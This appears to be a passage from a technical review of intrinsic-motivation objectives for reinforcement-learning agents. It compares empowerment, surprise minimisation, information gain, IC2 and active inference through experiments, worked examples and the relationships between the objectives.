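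After 5 million steps of training, each method was tested on 50 episodes for each of three random seeds. The comparison included a random policy and an "oracle" with privileged information. In *TwoRoom* and *OneRoomCapture3D* the oracle was a script that knew where the objects were, and in *DefendTheCenter* it was an agent trained on the game's real reward. The SMiRL agent treated its images as states.

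| Agent | Particles locked, small *TwoRoom* | Particles locked, large *TwoRoom* | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + infogain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Infogain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
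| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

IC2 was the only intrinsic reward that did well in all four tests. In *DefendTheCenter* its agent typically kept turning in one direction and shooting, and it killed about as many monsters as the agent trained on the real reward. However, the random policy's scores show that some of the tests were easy. On the small grid, the random policy locked 61% of the particles, a higher share than agents trained on five of the seven intrinsic rewards. The large grid is a better test of skill, and IC2 locked about twice as many particles there as the random policy did.

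Rhinehart and colleagues say in summary that both IC2 and the sum of niche creation and infogain gave a high degree of control in each environment. This is wrong for the sum in *DefendTheCenter*, where the agent rewarded with it killed no monsters. That agent behaved much like the infogain agent, which turned until a monster was close and then swung its view back and forth to keep the monster in the middle. The team suspects that infogain dominated the combined reward. This fits the goat example, since monsters that move unpredictably keep supplying information.

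The two agents also captured the box differently. The IC2 agent tended to walk up to it and freeze it. The agent with the summed reward tended to pin it against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. This counted as captured, and Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement earned extra infogain. IC2 did better on their measure of how widely the box's position varied, even though its capture score was lower. Results for the summed reward also varied more between training runs.

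Like the hut in the weather example, capturing the box is a disadvantage at first. Rhinehart and colleagues plotted the rewards over the first 20 steps of selected episodes. The IC2 and niche creation rewards fell while the agent moved in to trap the box, then rose once it was trapped. The effort is therefore worthwhile only if the episode is long enough.

Agents trained with infogain alone mostly watched. In the small *TwoRoom* the infogain agent saw 55% of the particles on average, against 28% for the random policy, but locked none. In *OneRoomCapture3D* it kept the box in view 54% of the time, against 16% for the random policy. The SMiRL agent often went to the dark room and left the particles moving. It locked fewer particles than the random policy on both grids and killed about half as many monsters in the arena, where an agent can avoid surprise more easily by turning away from the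 monsters than by shooting them.

The goat example predicts that the certainty agent will watch the particles, but the agent saw only about 1% of them on the small grid and almost none on the large one. This may be because its learned model was confident about where the particles were without seeing them. The certainty reward depends only on how concentrated a belief is, so a wrong belief receives the same reward as an equally concentrated correct one. Every reward based on beliefs carries this risk, although training the model on new experience should correct some mistakes.

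The IC2 agents also departed from the simple example, since they searched for particles when they could have held a vague, steady belief in the dark room. This may be partly because the program builds each belief from only five sampled guesses, so the belief about an unseen particle may shift from step to step even without new evidence. IC2 penalises those shifts, and tagging the particle ends them. If this explanation is right, a more exact model could make hiding more attractive. The experiments did not vary the number of guesses, so they cannot show whether it is right.

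### Maxwell's demon

Rhinehart and colleagues expect agents that capture information to gain control over their environments more generally. They base this expectation partly on the physics of Maxwell's demon. Their demon gathers gas molecules on one side of a container, whereas Maxwell's original demon sorts them by speed. This makes it closer to Szilard's engine, a later thought experiment based on a similar principle.

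The link to control comes from the formula for Helmholtz free energy, which measures a system's capacity to do work:

F = U − T × S

U is the system's energy, T its temperature and S its thermodynamic entropy. (This F differs from the free energy in Friston's theory, although the two have a similar mathematical form.) If sorting lowers S while U and T stay the same, F rises. The gas on one side could now push a piston, for example. Although the demon seems to create order without work, it doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because processing the information itself requires work.

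An agent in *TwoRoom* resembles Maxwell's demon because it must find out where the particles are before it can reduce their disorder. Rhinehart and colleagues expect it to build up an equivalent of potential energy in the process. They acknowledge that they treat this connection informally, and suggest that a formal treatment might show in which environments the method would lead to desirable behaviour. They also warn that an agent rewarded this way might trap or destroy living things.

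The step from regulation to influence holds for a gas but not for *TwoRoom*. A tagged particle stays where it is, and the agent can do nothing more with it. Tagging particles may even reduce the agent's influence, because it can no longer choose whether they keep moving.

### Why the empowerment agent locked no particles

This loss of influence may help to explain the result for empowerment, whose agent locked no particles on either grid. The team used a method from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. It trains neural networks to represent images and sequences of actions as lists of numbers, related by

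later situation = G × actions + noise

G is a matrix (a grid of numbers) that depends on the current situation. Empowerment is high when G makes different actions lead to clearly different results despite the noise. A standard calculation from communication theory gives the value of empowerment, which the agent receives as its reward.

Zhao and colleagues built the method to stabilise physical systems. Earlier work had found that agents maximising empowerment often settle at an unstable balance point, such as a pendulum standing upright. The method could balance a pendulum using images alone, but those images showed the whole pendulum. In Rhinehart and colleagues' tests, the program estimated empowerment from the current image, which does not show a particle in the other room. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent that cannot access the true state should calculate empowerment from an estimate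 of it. An empowerment agent that used IC2's beliefs would therefore have been a fairer comparison.

Even a perfect estimate might not have led the agent to tag particles. While a moving particle is within reach, the agent can either stop it by tagging it or let it keep moving. Tagging permanently removes that choice, so an agent that values options has a reason to leave the particle alone.

Rhinehart and colleagues report no controlling behaviour from this agent, although it saw the moving objects somewhat more often than the random policy did in the small *TwoRoom* and in *OneRoomCapture3D*, and killed slightly more monsters in *DefendTheCenter*. Its low scores for locking and capturing show that this form of empowerment did not lead it to search for objects out of view and stop them. It may still have done well at its own objective, because those scores measure regulation, while empowerment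 measures influence.

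## What is empowerment, and how do agents that maximise it behave?

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so calculating it requires predicting the results of actions the agent may never take. Researchers have calculated it exactly for small grids and approximately for pendulums, simulated robots and a survival game. Agents that maximise empowerment move away from walls, hold pendulums upright and gather tools. But their behaviour depends heavily on how far ahead the calculation extends and which outcomes the designer includes.

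### Actions as messages

In the theory of communication, a channel carries messages from a sender to a receiver, sometimes with errors. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing messages could create between what goes in and what comes out. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, another of their papers from 2005, treat the agent as both sender and receiver. The message is a sequence of n actions, the world is the channel, and what arrives is the reading of the agent's sensor n steps later:

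empowerment of a state = largest possible mutual information between the next n actions and the observation that follows them

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably produce either of two readings has 1 bit.

Suppose an agent on a grid can stay still or move one cell up, down, left or right, and it senses its position. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one cell, so the agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

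| Starting point | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

On open ground, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. With two steps, there are 25 possible action sequences but only 13 cells to end up in, because some sequences lead to the same cell. For example, moving left and then right has the same result as staying still twice. An agent that maximises empowerment would leave the corner for open ground, where it can reach more cells.

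Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. On open ground, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits near a fixed box, because the box blocks some paths, and rises to as much as 7.79 bits near a box the agent can push, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if the sensor leaves out the position of the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because effects the agent cannot sense do not count.

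Noise also lowers empowerment, from 1 bit for a perfect switch to 0.53 bits for one that fails 10% of the time. A switch that fails half the time gives zero empowerment, because the lamp is then equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does. Variety that the agent does not cause adds no empowerment. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, give the example of television static. An agent rewarded only for varied observations would stay in front of the screen, but static adds no empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels.

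### How far ahead to look

The designer has to choose n, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and this choice can reverse which of two places scores higher. For example, an agent at the centre of a sealed room of three by three cells can reach all nine in two steps (3.17 bits), while an agent at the dead end of a long corridor one cell wide can reach only three (1.58 bits). In fifteen steps, the agent in the room can still reach only nine cells, but the one in the corridor can reach sixteen (4 bits).

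If the horizon is too long, empowerment can stop distinguishing between states. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of ten steps, it tended to be highest in cells with short average paths to the rest of the maze. But if the horizon were long enough for the agent to reach any cell from any other, every cell would score 6.64 bits.

Events that the agent cannot undo would still affect empowerment over a long horizon. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death by assuming that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. Cells near a predator would then have lower empowerment if the horizon is long enough for the predator to catch the agent.

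### From exact values to estimates

For a small world whose probabilities are all known, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds empowerment exactly. Suppose a faulty lamp always stays dark when its switch is off, and lights only half the time when the switch is on. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a mix of actions, such as 50% on and 50% off.
2. It scores each action by how much its results differ from the average results of the mix. "Off" scores 0.42 bits and "on" scores 0.21.
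3. It makes the higher-scoring action more frequent, so the share of "on" falls to 46%.
4. It repeats this until the scores are equal. Here both reach 0.32 bits when the share of "on" is 40%, and 0.32 bits is the empowerment.

The computation this requires grows exponentially with the horizon. On the grid, ten steps allow almost 10 million action sequences. A robot that can set its motors to any value within a range has infinitely many.

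Mohamed and Rezende dealt with larger problems in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) by training a neural network, called a decoder, to work out the agent's actions from their outcome. The accuracy of its guesses gives a lower bound on empowerment:

empowerment ≥ average of log (probability the decoder gives to the actions taken ÷ probability with which the agent chose them)

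Suppose the agent turns the switch that fails 10% of the time on and off equally often. If the decoder gives a probability of 90% to the setting that matches the lamp, the bound is 0.53 bits, which is the exact value. A probability of 60% is too low and gives a bound of 0.20 bits, while 99% is too high and gives 0.32 bits. Training the decoder therefore raises the bound towards the true value, while another network adjusts the mix of actions to make the bound as high as possible.

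A low estimate can mean either that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is poor. An agent trained on such estimates may therefore favour places where its actions are easy to decode, even if it has more influence elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues argue that these estimates are biased, are unstable in training and require a lot of data. Their method, which Rhinehart and colleagues used for their empowerment agent, needs no such decoder and has fewer networks to train.

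### What an agent could do and what it does

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, distinguish potential empowerment from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment, the quantity defined above, is a maximum over everything the agent might do, so it is a property of the agent's state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and outcomes under a particular way of behaving. A person beside a perfect switch has 1 bit of potential empowerment. Their effective empowerment is also 1 bit if they set the switch by tossing a fair coin, but 0.47 bits if they choose "on" 90% of the time and zero if they always leave it on.

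An agent that maximises effective empowerment uses its influence in as many distinguishable ways as it can. One that maximises potential empowerment goes where it has many options and tries to keep them, so it may look inactive once it gets there.

The result also depends on whether the agent's options are fixed sequences of actions or policies that react to events. A footballer who can adjust during the run-up has much more influence over where the ball goes than one who must plan every movement beforehand. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment using fixed sequences, while Ji and colleagues use policies that react.

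### Why empowered controllers balance a pendulum

Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a pendulum 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram. Holding it horizontal would take a torque of 9.8 newton metres, but the controller could apply at most 1, so it could not push the pendulum straight to the top. The controller was given the equations of motion but no reward for height. At every moment it chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment, calculated half a second ahead.

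If actions and noise are both small, their effects on the outcome are approximately linear, and empowerment has a simple formula:

empowerment = sum over directions of ½ log (1 + sensitivity × effort)

A direction is an independent way in which actions can change the outcome. Sensitivity is how much a small action in that direction changes the outcome, relative to the noise, and effort is the share of a limited budget used in that direction. Empowerment is therefore high where small actions have large effects.

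For a pendulum, empowerment is highest in the upright position. A push that gives this pendulum a speed of 1 degree per second at the top changes its angle by about 0.73 degrees in half a second, because gravity adds to the motion. The same push at the bottom changes the angle by only about 0.32 degrees, because gravity opposes the motion. With the same effort and the same noise, the controller can therefore produce more distinguishable outcomes from the top.

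The controller started with the pendulum hanging down and swung it higher and higher at full torque. The pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, and the controller then needed only very small torques to keep it there. The method also balanced a double pendulum whose only motor was at the joint between its two links, and balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart.

In these cases, maximising influence leads to regulation. The upright position is unstable, so without corrections the pendulum would fall to where the controller has less influence. The controller has to hold the angle within a narrow range to keep its influence, even though empowerment doesn't reward steadiness. Letting the pendulum hang would keep it just as steady, but the controller's empowerment would be lower.

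The result depends on the controller being weak. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that a controller with unlimited force could reach any state without a clever strategy. They also acknowledge that their method leads only to particular points, and that choosing the best next step probably won't be enough for a system as complex as a humanoid robot. They expect practical systems to combine empowerment with specific goals and a learned model.

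Zhao and colleagues developed a method that estimates empowerment by learning the effects of actions from experience. They used the pendulum to compare estimation methods because theory already shows where its empowerment should be highest. They report that earlier estimators produced the right pattern in simple systems but failed in more complicated ones. Ji and colleagues later reran part of this comparison with a pendulum and with a ball in a walled box. Zhao and colleagues' method correctly gave the highest values to the upright position and the centre of the box, while the 2015 method identified neither. These results are useful support, although each map came from a single training run.

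### Robots, a ball and a survival game

A pendulum has few moving parts, and larger worlds require a different way to count options. Ji and colleagues count skills, which are policies that react to events and have different results. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together. A positioning policy looks for places with many options, and a skill policy takes a numerical label that tells it which skill to carry out. Each training episode has the same steps:

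1. The positioning policy controls the agent for the first part of the episode.
2. The program picks a label at random, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier guesses the label from the state where the skill began and a later state. The skill policy earns more reward when these guesses are good, so different labels come to produce different results.
4. The program estimates the empowerment of a state from the average value of eight random skills started there. This estimate is the positioning policy's reward.

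The estimate is a version of Mohamed and Rezende's bound that uses skills instead of action sequences. If the agent could carry out four skills with completely different results from a state, that state would have at least 2 bits of empowerment.

Ji and colleagues tested the method in four settings, with five training runs in each. *Ant* and *AntSoccer* use a simulated four-legged robot and a ball in a walled arena. *BuilderBench* has a robot gripper and three cubes. *Craftax-Classic* is a fast version of Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies.

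| Setting | Outcomes that count | What the positioning policy did | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ant* | All 42 readings of the robot and ball | Walked to the centre and stayed | Spread out across the arena |
| *AntSoccer* | Position of the ball | Walked to the ball | Kicked it in different directions |
| *BuilderBench* | Positions of the cubes | Moved behind the cubes and stayed | Knocked them in different directions |
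| *Craftax-Classic* | Contents of the inventory | Gathered materials and made tools | Built, mined, planted and fought |

The team also trained agents with Zhao and colleagues' method and the 2015 method in the first three settings. In *Ant* these agents barely moved, and in the other two they did not reliably reach the ball or stay near the cubes. Some of the gap may come from the implementations, which the team had to write largely from the published descriptions. The older methods also measure the effects of fixed sequences of actions, which seriously handicaps an agent that has to walk up to a ball and kick it.

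In *Craftax-Classic*, the SEE agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result Ji and colleagues cite for an exploration method without a task reward is about 5.5. They say the amount of training was the same, but they report it as 1 billion steps in the results and 2 billion in their list of settings, so the comparison may be uneven.

The agent also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing all influence when it dies. An agent trained only to survive also learned to avoid danger, but not the more complex crafting. Early in training, the SEE agent also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which the team describes as building a house to keep out enemies. These are selected episodes, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurred.

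The achievements are weaker evidence about empowerment than the robot results, because the agent's progress in the game depended a lot on a reward that encourages exploration. The skill policy's reward began as this exploratory version and gradually changed into a proper estimate of empowerment. When the team kept the exploratory version throughout, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, although its reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. When they used the proper estimate from the start, it learned far fewer. In the robot experiments, the choice of reward made little difference, and the agents went where theory predicts.

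### Which outcomes count

*Ant* and *AntSoccer* use the same arena and robot, but the agent learned to go to different places in each because the designers counted different outcomes. Empowerment gives equal credit for any two outcomes that the agent can tell apart, so the prisoner from the first section gains more empowerment from a lamp with sixteen colours than from a working door latch. Designers who care about some outcomes more than others have to build that preference into the measure.

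Ji and colleagues did this in *Craftax-Classic* by counting only inventory contents. They left out health, hunger and thirst because otherwise the agent could gain empowerment from being able to make itself less healthy. This choice is sensible, but it makes resource gathering less of a discovery, because an agent rewarded for being able to bring about many different inventories has an obvious reason to collect things. The same choice would matter even more for an agent designed to maximise a person's empowerment, since the person might value very different outcomes.

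Continuous outcomes cause a further problem. If an agent could set a leg to any angle and read that angle with perfect precision, it could distinguish infinitely many outcomes and gain unlimited empowerment from tiny twitches. Ji and colleagues add random noise to the classifier's input so that only larger differences count, and they also limit the classifier's form. When they tried a more flexible classifier in *Ant*, the empowerment estimates rose, but the agents explored less and ended farther from the centre. A rising estimate therefore does not show that the agent is gaining influence that a person would recognise.

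### Do people seek influence?

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that empowerment helps explain how people learn about causes. Knowing what causes what lets people produce more outcomes on purpose, and trying to control things is a good way to learn what causes what. The researchers tested whether people distinguish outcomes they can control from outcomes that merely vary.

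In the first experiment, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot, and dropping a star into a slot produced another star:

- One machine produced the same size of star from every slot. Its three slots led to a single outcome, so it offered 0 bits of empowerment.
- One produced a star that matched the size of the slot, which offered 1.58 bits.
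- One produced stars of random sizes, which again offered 0 bits.

After watching 27 stars come out, participants had to make things the machines had not yet produced. When asked for an extra small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new extra small slot on the matching machine (the team puts chance at 33%). These tests show that many participants understood the machines, but not that people like influence for its own sake, because the matching machine was the best way to make what was asked for.

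The team then asked which machine participants would keep. When the purpose was to "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine, while 20% of children and about 7% of adults chose the random one. (The paper prints 66.7% for adults choosing the random machine, which is impossible alongside the 75% and does not fit its other statistics.) About 18% of adults therefore chose the machine that always made the same star, more than twice the share that chose the random machine. Empowerment alone does not predict that difference, since both machines offer 0 bits. The adults may also have valued reliability.

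When the purpose was play, 59% of adults still chose the matching machine, but only 31% of children did. The children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Play is closer to having no task, so the children's results give little support to the idea that they seek empowerment whatever they are doing. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to new information.

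A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines whose stars varied in both size and brightness. On one machine the slot determined size and brightness was random, and on the other the slot determined brightness and size was random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine whose slot determined size. When asked about making things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the other machine. Participants could therefore tell which feature their actions controlled, even when another feature varied just as much, but the questions again gave them a goal.

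Yiu and colleagues review older studies of infants that come closer to showing behaviour without a task. In the 1970s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In similar experiments, babies kept repeating the action that worked even when they only glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when their own actions produced the effect, but not when it happened without them. This suggests that they found influence itself rewarding, since the moving mobile looked the same in both cases.

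A more recent study found that babies alternated between kicking and keeping still. Alternating moves the mobile less than constant kicking would, so it is hard to explain if the mobile's movement is the reward. It fits empowerment, which requires different actions to have different results. It also fits curiosity, because a baby who wants to know whether kicking moves the mobile has to stop kicking now and then.

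## How are the objectives related mathematically?

A baby who alternates between kicking and keeping still sees a mobile that varies, and the baby's own kicks cause most of the variation. A mobile in a draughty room may vary just as much without any help from the baby. One equation separates these two kinds of variety and makes it possible to compare the objectives directly:

H(O) = I(A;O) + H(O|A)

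H(O) is the entropy of the outcomes the agent observes. I(A;O) is the mutual information between its actions and those outcomes. H(O|A) is the uncertainty about the outcomes that remains for someone who knows the actions. In words,

variety of outcomes = variety due to the agent's actions + variety due to noise

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn a lamp on or off, and a faulty switch does the opposite 10% of the time. The lamp is on half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The agent's actions account for 0.53 bits of this and the faulty switch for the other 0.47.

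The entropy of outcomes, H(O), is the sum of I(A;O), which measures how much the agent's actions influence outcomes, and H(O|A), the noise that remains once the actions are known. State-entropy maximisation raises the whole sum, so it rewards noise as much as influence. Surprise minimisation lowers the whole sum. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A;O) over all action distributions, and noise reduces it.

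Surprise minimisation and empowerment therefore both penalise noise. If an agent always leaves the faulty switch off, the lamp still comes on one time in ten, so the agent's average surprise is 0.47 bits per observation. Repairing the switch lowers average surprise to zero and raises empowerment from 0.53 bits to 1 bit. Removing the bulb lowers both to zero. A surprise minimiser has no reason to choose the repair over the removal. An entropy maximiser gains nothing from the repair, because it can already get 1 bit of entropy from the faulty lamp.

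### Three rooms with a lamp

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three rooms and stay there. The switch room has a lamp that the agent can turn on and off reliably. The flicker room has a lamp that goes on and off at random, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The unlit room has a lamp that is always off. The agent can see the lamp clearly in every room, and nothing else varies. The table gives the values in bits.

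| Room | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch room | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flicker room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unlit room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A surprise minimiser does equally well in the switch room and the unlit room, since it can leave the switch alone, but does worse in the flicker room. An empowerment maximiser does best in the switch room and scores zero in the other two. An entropy maximiser does equally well in the switch room and the flicker room, and scores zero in the unlit room.

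Thus, under each objective, a different pair of rooms gets the same score. Surprise minimisation is the opposite of entropy maximisation. It isn't the opposite of empowerment, because the switch room gets the top score under both.

Practical exploration methods only approximate entropy maximisation. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) treats random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module as ways to estimate the entropy of an agent's inputs. The SMiRL experiments therefore compared an agent rewarded for lowering this entropy with agents rewarded, roughly, for raising it.

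### Holding a switch without using it

An agent in the switch room can get the best possible score for both surprise and empowerment by leaving the lamp off. Its observations never vary, so its surprise falls to zero as its model learns what to expect. Its empowerment is 1 bit throughout, because it could turn the lamp on at any time. Empowerment measures available influence, while surprise minimisation penalises only the variety that the agent observes. Similarly, an empowered controller holding a pendulum upright has a lot of influence over it but uses very little.

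The two objectives conflict if the reward is for effective empowerment, which counts only the influence an agent uses. I(A;O) can never be larger than H(O), so an agent whose observations never vary has no effective empowerment. Adding the two rewards with equal weight gives a simple result:

I(A;O) − H(O) = −H(O|A)

The reward for using influence cancels the penalty for the variety that this influence creates, leaving only a penalty for noise. An agent trained on this sum would neither gain nor lose by using the lamp, and would just avoid the flicker room.

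The three rooms leave out the case where something outside keeps disturbing a lamp that the agent can reset. In that case, the agent may have to use its influence to keep surprise low.

### Expected free energy

Active inference gives each plan a score called expected free energy, and lower scores are better. Kiefer sets out its two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distribution of outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the distribution it prefers. Ambiguity is the entropy the observations would have even if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects to meet. It is high where the senses are unreliable.

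Suppose an animal's built-in preferences assign a probability of 90% to seeing food and 10% to seeing none. It can visit one of two feeders, each full half the time. One is well lit, so the animal will see whether it holds food. The other is so dark that the animal is equally likely to think it sees food whether or not any is there.

| Feeder | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
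| Well lit | 0.74 bits | 0 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Dark | 0.74 bits | 1 bit | 1.74 bits |

Both feeders have the same predicted observations, so they carry the same risk. The animal goes to the well-lit one because what it sees there will be informative. If a third feeder were well lit and full 90% of the time, its predicted observations would match the preferences exactly, and its score would be zero.

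The same score can be written in another way:

expected free energy = average surprise under the preferences − information gain

Information gain is how much the observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state. At the well-lit feeder, the average surprise is 1.74 bits and the information gain is 1 bit, which leaves 0.74 bits. At the dark feeder, the average surprise is also 1.74 bits, but the information gain is zero, so all 1.74 bits remain.

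In this version, active inference and SMiRL both penalise surprise, but SMiRL measures it against a record of the current episode, while active inference measures it against preferences the agent already has. Active inference also subtracts information gain, which Seth and colleagues use to explain why an agent would leave the dark room.

### Is empowerment active inference without risk?

Kiefer discusses a claim by Friston and four co-authors that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which every plan is equally risky. To support this claim, Kiefer first drops the preferences from expected free energy, which leaves only information gain. The agent then maximises the mutual information between hidden states and observations. By choosing its actions, the agent also in effect chooses which hidden states come about, so Kiefer concludes that it is effectively maximising the mutual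 information between actions and observations, as in empowerment.

The last step holds only under a strong condition. If actions affect observations only by changing hidden states S, then

I(S;O) = I(A;O) + I(S;O|A)

The term I(S;O|A) measures how much an agent that knows its actions can still learn about hidden states from its observations. When the actions completely determine the hidden states, this term is zero and I(S;O) equals I(A;O). But in the flicker room, the lamp's state is random and the agent can see it, so I(S;O) is 1 bit and I(A;O) is 0.

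Another problem is that expected free energy scores one plan at a time. The actions within a plan are fixed, so information gain comes only from what they leave undetermined. An agent that plans to turn on the lamp in the switch room already knows what it will see, so its information gain is 0. In the flicker room it gains 1 bit at every tick. The flicker room therefore scores higher than the switch room on information gain but lower on empowerment. Similarly, Rhinehart and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for information gain mostly watched moving objects without stopping them.

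Even taken literally, the original claim doesn't make the two objectives agree here. If every plan has the same risk, their scores differ only in ambiguity. Ambiguity is zero in all three rooms because the agent can always see the lamp, so active inference would score the rooms equally, while empowerment would still score the switch room highest.

Kiefer also offers a formal derivation, which writes the mutual information between plans and observations as

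entropy of plans − entropy of observations given the plan

This combines parts of two identities that Kiefer states correctly earlier in the paper: the entropy of plans minus the entropy of plans given the observations, and the entropy of observations minus the entropy of observations given the plan. The mixed version is correct only if plans and observations have the same entropy. If the unlit room had two buttons that did nothing, and the agent pressed each half the time, the mixed version would give 1 bit, but the correct value is 0.

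Kiefer's broader point, that empowerment and information gain both reward variety only if it is informative, is more convincing. For empowerment, observations have to be informative about the agent's own actions, and for information gain, about the parts of the world that the agent is uncertain about.

### Replacing one objective with another

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, asked whether active inference has to use expected free energy at all. Earlier papers had presented learning, the scoring of plans and the choice of action as parts of one process, which suggested that no other objective would fit. Biehl and colleagues separated the process into steps:

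1. The agent uses its past observations and actions to update its beliefs.
2. For every possible sequence of future actions, it predicts the observations and hidden states that would follow.
3. An intrinsic motivation turns those predictions into a score for each sequence.
4. The agent picks the sequence with the best score, or picks at random in a way that favours better scores.

Only the third step depends on the objective. The paper gives formulas for four objectives that can fill it, and all of them use predictions from the second step:

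| Objective | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy, without preferences | Observations that are reliable guides to hidden states and reveal how the world works |
| Empowerment | Reaching a position from which later actions could strongly affect a later observation |
| Predictive information | Earlier observations that carry a lot of information about later ones |
| Knowledge seeking | Observations that reveal how the world works |

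Predictive information rewards variety in observations when earlier observations help predict later ones, and it doesn't penalise other variety. Suppose a coin toss will set a lamp either on or off for good. After one look, the agent can predict every later look, so the predictive information is 1 bit. It is 0 for a lamp that flickers at random, because earlier looks don't help predict later ones, and also 0 for a lamp that is always off, because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

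Biehl and colleagues mostly leave out the preferences because someone has to specify them from outside. They note that a designer could add the same preferences to any of the other objectives. Kiefer instead treats preferences as intrinsic because they are built into the agent. In both accounts, the preferences are a separate choice from the reward for information.

The paper also weakens the idea that expected free energy follows directly from the free energy that perception minimises. Biehl and colleagues looked for a model of the world in which ordinary approximate inference would produce the 2015 version of active inference. They couldn't find one in the literature or construct one, so they had to add a step that feeds the agent's current beliefs into its prior over actions.

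The framework unifies how agents make predictions and choose actions. The same predictions still score differently under different objectives, so the objectives may lead to very different behaviour. Biehl and colleagues left the comparison of that behaviour to later studies.

### One distance for many objectives

Hafner and colleagues tried to unify the objectives in a framework that minimises a single quantity, the distance between two probability distributions. The actual distribution describes the agent's inputs and its other variables, such as its actions and beliefs. The target distribution describes what should happen according to the agent's model, and it also serves as the agent's preferences. Perception lowers the distance by changing the agent's beliefs, and action lowers it by changing the inputs.

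The distance splits into parts, one of which is a bound on the mutual information between the inputs and the agent's other variables. Different choices of variable produce different known objectives for the agent's future:

| Variable | Term that the framework rewards |
|---|---|
| Actions, if the target treats them as unrelated to inputs | Entropy of actions |
| Actions, if the target links them to inputs | Empowerment |
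| Skills | Skill discovery, in which different skills lead to different inputs |
| Hidden states | Information gain about the current situation |
| Model parameters | Information gain about how the world works |

This supports the conclusion that empowerment and information gain have the same mathematical form but concern different things. The framework uses effective empowerment, whereas the 2005 measure captures potential empowerment.

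Empowerment is also only one part of the distance the agent minimises. If the target gives equal preference to every input, and the model has learned to infer actions from inputs as well as possible, the distance depends only on H(O), the total variety of inputs, and is smallest when H(O) is largest. In the lamp rooms, the empowerment part favours the switch room, but the remaining part rewards noise, which offsets that advantage in the flicker room. The agent therefore does equally well in both rooms, as an entropy maximiser would.

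Other targets lead to other behaviour. Rearranging the identity behind SMiRL's reward gives

distance from the target = average surprise under the target − entropy of what happens

A surprise minimiser tries to lower the first quantity on the right, and an entropy maximiser tries to raise the second. Minimising the whole distance makes the agent's inputs match the target. If the target is light 90% of the time and darkness 10%, the agent should spend 10% of its time in the dark, whereas reducing surprise alone would keep it in the light permanently. Hafner and colleagues argue that an active inference agent would also settle on the most probable input if it ran out of things to learn, while their agent would keep a larger niche.

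Much therefore depends on the choice of target. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can describe any system, since one can always choose the system's actual behaviour as the target. This is close to Thornton's objection that almost any behaviour counts as surprise reduction under some model. Hafner and colleagues suggest a more specific hypothesis, that intelligent agents use especially flexible models as targets, but their paper includes no experiments to test it.

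### The maximum occupancy principle

The objectives so far all score what the agent observes or what it could make happen. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to maximise the entropy of their future paths, meaning the sequences of actions they take and states they pass through. At each step the agent's expected reward is

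α × entropy of the next action + β × entropy of the next state, given that action

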